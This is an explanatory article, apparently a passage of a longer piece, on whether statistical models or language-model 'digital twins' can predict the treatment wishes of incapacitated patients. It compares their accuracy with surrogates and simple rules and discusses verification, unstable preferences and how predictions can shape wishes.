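Researchers can test a digital twin by asking the person it models the same question, but doctors would most like a prediction when that person can't answer, such as after a stroke or an accident, or because of dementia. According to I.M. Matters' *Nearly one-third of older adults need end-of-life decisions made but lack ability* (2010), in a study of 3,746 people who had died aged 60 or over, about 30% had needed a treatment decision near the end of life when they could no longer make one.

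People can leave written instructions called advance directives, but only about 1 in 3 American adults has recorded any wishes about end-of-life care, according to KPBS's *New Medicare rule could make end-of-life care conversations more common, doctors say* (2026). *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* also points out that a directive often doesn't cover the situation the patient ends up in.

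Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question (what would the patient have decided?) and a moral claim (that doctors should follow that decision). A computer could help only with the factual question.

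### How often relatives are right

David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' wishes in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). In each study, patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and their surrogates separately guessed their answers. In one study, patients imagined that they had spent months in a coma after a stroke, on a ventilator and unlikely to wake, and said whether they would want doctors to restart their heart if it stopped.

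Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about what the patient wanted 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were considerably more accurate.

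The 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how predictable the answers were. Another study with the same main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients about treatments for a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time when the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates did no better than chance at predicting whether patients would join one kind of drug trial.

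Relatives also tend to overrate their knowledge. In Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues' *I Wish I Knew* (2025), more than 80% of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over thought they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. They answered an average of 1.9 out of three questions about medical treatment correctly.

Predicting a patient's wishes more accurately wouldn't guarantee that anyone follows them. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,965 people read about imaginary patients and said what the surrogate should do. When a patient had asked in writing for life-sustaining treatment, respondents recommended it 66% of the time if the patient didn't have dementia, but only 41% of the time if the patient did.

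### From similar patients to the patient's own words

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, perhaps a computer could do better. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tried a single rule for everybody. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68% probably because these scenarios were easier.)

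So people who knew the patient predicted no better than a rule based only on the diagnosis. But the rule and the relatives can be wrong about different patients. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse treatment in a coma and 25 would want it. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone is right about the 75 and wrong about the 25. Relatives might be right about 62 of the 75 and 13 of the 25, which also adds up to 75. Patients with an unusual wish would therefore be much better off with the relatives' predictions.

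In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor that would allow for differences between people. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, it would work like this:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various situations.
2. A statistical model learns which characteristics go with which choices.
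3. When a patient can't decide, the doctor enters the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model estimates how likely the patient is to want each treatment.

Critics objected that a prediction based on a patient's age, religion and education leaves out the patient's own reasons, even if it is accurate. A devout man, for example, may disagree with most devout men about ventilators.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed fine-tuning a language model on material such as the patient's emails, social media posts, health records and questionnaire answers, then using this digital twin only to predict what the patient would choose.

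### What researchers have built

Nobody has yet finished and formally tested the personalised predictor that Earp's team described. The closest work is by two of its critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, and their colleagues, who used data from 1,811 Swiss adults to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) compares a model using demographic facts, one using information that a hospital would probably have on file, and one using more about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

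That is a real but modest achievement. In the sample that Meier and colleagues took from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of people wanted CPR. If the larger sample was similar, always guessing "yes" would be right about 63% of the time, and the best model's use of personal data added only seven or eight percentage points. The partners could also answer "don't know", so they may have scored lower than if they had been required to guess.

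Language models have scored similarly on easier material. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 correctly predicted 70.5% of 50 cancer patients' choices when given 28 earlier choices by each patient. Given only five, it predicted 53%, barely better than a coin toss. A follow-up on kidney transplants, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, reached 80%.

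Both studies used synthetic patients, which a computer generated from real people's answers. In the kidney study, a formula set how each patient weighed a longer wait against a better kidney, and the weights stayed the same for every question. A frightened or confused person might be less consistent.

| Who or what made the prediction | Whose choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates, 2006 review | Patients in 16 studies | 68% |
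| Surrogates, 2007 comparison | Patients in the easier scenarios | 78.4% |
| One rule for everybody | The same patients | 78.5% |
| Always guessing "yes" to CPR | Swiss adults with partners | about 63% |
| Best machine-learning model, CPR only | Swiss adults | 70.6% |
| GPT-4, cancer treatment | Synthetic patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, kidney offers | Synthetic patients | 80% |

The rows come from different questions, so the 80% doesn't mean that GPT-4 is better than a wife or husband.

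Two studies of a related problem give some reason to doubt that language models are the right tool. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) looked at people's opinions on which patient should receive an organ. Showing a language model 20 of someone's earlier answers hardly improved its predictions, while a small neural network trained on the same answers got up to 82% right. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) gave language models people's written explanations as well as their choices, and the models still didn't beat a simple weighted sum.

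The simple methods, though, need many answers from the patient about the same kind of choice, and most unconscious patients haven't left them. A language model is appealing because it could use whatever the patient did leave. But an old email about a holiday may not help predict whether the patient would want a ventilator. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that even a person's life story was a poor guide to their end-of-life choices.

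### Right for the wrong reasons

Starke and Jox (2024) argued that a language model might give the right answer without understanding why the patient would want it. It might repeat the most common view in its training data, which would happen to be right for most patients. Its answer might also change from favouring treatment to opposing it when a doctor rewords the question.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) replies that a family can respect Grandpa's refusal of treatment without knowing the reason for it. The paper also suggests that the model could provide evidence. For example, the model might cite a 1990 email in which John told a friend, whose father could no longer speak after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family could then judge how much weight the email deserves.

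This is a good reply when such an email exists, because anyone can check the email. It is weaker when the model has only scattered hints, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any answer, and that reason may have nothing to do with how the model reached the answer.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* questions in its title how much the personalised predictor (P4) adds. If John's emails state his wishes, a search of his inbox might be enough. If they never mention the subject, it is unclear what the model could learn from them. The predictor would be most useful for cases in between, where many small remarks point the same way and no relative has time to read them all. Nobody has measured how common those cases are.

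Earp's team also relies on the Stanford digital twins' normalised accuracy of about 85%, but always guessing the most common answer already scores 75%.

### Old statements and new situations

John was healthy when he wrote his email, and he was thinking about somebody else. He might feel differently about losing his speech if he could still recognise his grandchildren. Earp's team accepts that people often predict their own future wishes badly, but points out that this problem applies equally to advance directives and to relatives, who also rely on old conversations. A model could at least use what the patient wrote last month, while a directive may be many years old.

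Some recorded wishes also rest on mistakes. *Most ED Patients Overestimate Success of CPR* describes a survey of 149 emergency patients aged 65 or over, most of whom overestimated the chance of surviving after CPR. Fewer than 20% of people whose hearts stop in hospital survive, according to The Bottom Line's *Shared Decision Making in Resuscitation Decisions*. Suppose a woman says yes to CPR because she believes it works 70% of the time. A model that predicts a yes would match her answer, but she might have refused if she had known the odds. The Swiss models predict the answers people gave, even if those answers rested on mistaken beliefs about CPR.

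A group that wanted to build a resuscitation predictor ran into this sort of difficulty at the start. They asked in BMJ whether it should predict the instruction in a patient's file or the one the patient would have wanted. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in medical records agreed with patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time. A model trained on those records would learn to predict what hospitals do, perhaps very accurately, rather than what patients want.

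### When nobody can check the answer

Predictions of what an incapacitated patient would want are hard to check, because a patient who dies can't be asked and illness may have changed the mind of one who recovers. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, the AI researcher behind a project at Harborview, an American hospital, can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. He aims to predict correctly about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly how often relatives do.

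Checking only survivors also hides the worst mistakes. A patient who gets CPR because the predictor wrongly predicted she wanted it may survive and report the error. But if the hospital withholds CPR because of a wrong prediction that she would refuse it, she dies and the error never appears in the results. A predictor could therefore look more accurate by recommending that more of the doubtful patients go untreated.

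Earp and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm a relative's guess either, so methods should be compared on questions that people can still answer. They suggest giving healthy people imaginary scenarios, as the older studies did, and also questioning people who are close to losing the ability to decide, then questioning them again, where possible, after they recover.

That is a fair way to choose between a computer and a relative, but it can't show that either is right two-thirds of the time for patients who are actually incapacitated, because the evidence comes from people imagining an illness. For a patient with no relatives, the alternative to a computer is having no information about her wishes, so even a mediocre predictor might help.

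Relatives seem open to the idea. Of 26 experienced surrogates interviewed for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 supported using a predictor, though a common theme was that surrogates should keep the final decision. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient.

### Is there a settled wish to predict?

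All of this assumes the patient had a wish for the computer to find. But people may make up an answer on the spot, as Anna did about taller buildings, and psychologists have good evidence that the answer depends on how somebody asks.

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. One bet might give a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and the other an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, each with a small loss otherwise. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but the same people often put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the dollar amounts when they name a price. Neither answer is obviously the person's real preference, so even a computer that predicted both perfectly couldn't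 be used to determine which bet the person wanted.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked why, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other one. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

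A decision about a ventilator matters much more than a choice between faces on cards, and people may be harder to fool about things they care about. But the same group later altered people's answers to a moral questionnaire, and most participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, with some arguing for it. This casts doubt on treating a patient's stated reasons as a reliable sign of a settled wish.

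Constructed wishes can still be predictable. In Meier and colleagues' survey, 94.6% of people said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover. Many of them may never have thought about it before, but if nearly everyone gives the same answer, a computer can predict it. Closer decisions, such as whether to have CPR in one's current state of health, are harder to predict because a different wording or a bad week might change the answer.

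Studies that ask people the same thing twice find that most treatment wishes last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma, Nguyen and Bronheim in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes unpredictably. If 30% of people reverse a yes-or-no answer, even a perfect record of what everyone wants today will match only 70% of their later answers. The relatives' 68% can't be judged against that 70%, because it comes from patients and surrogates answering about the same moment. Changes of mind over the years would add to the surrogates' errors.

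A patient's answer can change even if the first one expressed a real wish. Someone who learns to live well with a disability may have a new wish that is just as firm as the old one. People then have to choose which of the two wishes the computer should predict, and they can't base that choice on accuracy.

Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008) conclude in *Substituted Judgment* that the evidence undermines the moral basis of substituted judgment. That seems too strong for a patient who refused blood transfusions all her life. It is more persuasive for someone who never thought about the matter, since there may be no fact about what he would have chosen, and his answer might have depended on which doctor asked.

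### When the prediction changes the wish

Telling people what they will want can change what they want. A prediction can't change the earlier wishes of a patient who is already unconscious, but it could change the wishes of anyone who uses a predictor beforehand. Earp's team welcomes the suggestion that the model fill in a draft advance directive while the person is still well, for the person to correct and approve.

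Suppose (the numbers are invented) the drafts are right for 70 people in 100, and half of the other 30 find their drafts reasonable and sign them. The directives now agree with the predictions 85% of the time, although the model predicts no better than before. Choice blindness suggests that some of those 15 people would explain why the draft was right. In a later experiment by Johansson and Hall's group, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again, so the new preference can last beyond the conversation.

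Other people react the opposite way and refuse something because a computer told them they would accept it. Election forecasts can also change the behavior they predict. In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster who knows how voters will react can still publish a forecast that comes true, as long as small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the vote.

The same reasoning applies to one person. Let *p* be the announced chance that Anna will accept a ventilator, and suppose that hearing it makes her actual chance 0.3 + 0.5*p*. If the computer announces 40%, her chance becomes 50%, and if it announces 80%, her chance becomes 70%. Only an announcement of 60% is correct, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

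Now suppose Anna is more suggestible. Her chance of accepting a ventilator is 20% if she hears any figure below 50%, and 80% if she hears 50% or more. The computer would be perfectly calibrated whether it announced 20% or 80%, and whoever picks the number is choosing whether Anna will probably accept.

A clinic could reduce this problem by asking Anna both before and after showing her the prediction, and keeping both answers. If her second answer is closer to the prediction, seeing it may have reminded her of something she cares about, or it may have persuaded her to agree with it. Asking her again a few months later, without showing her the prediction, would show whether the change had lasted but not which of these had caused it.
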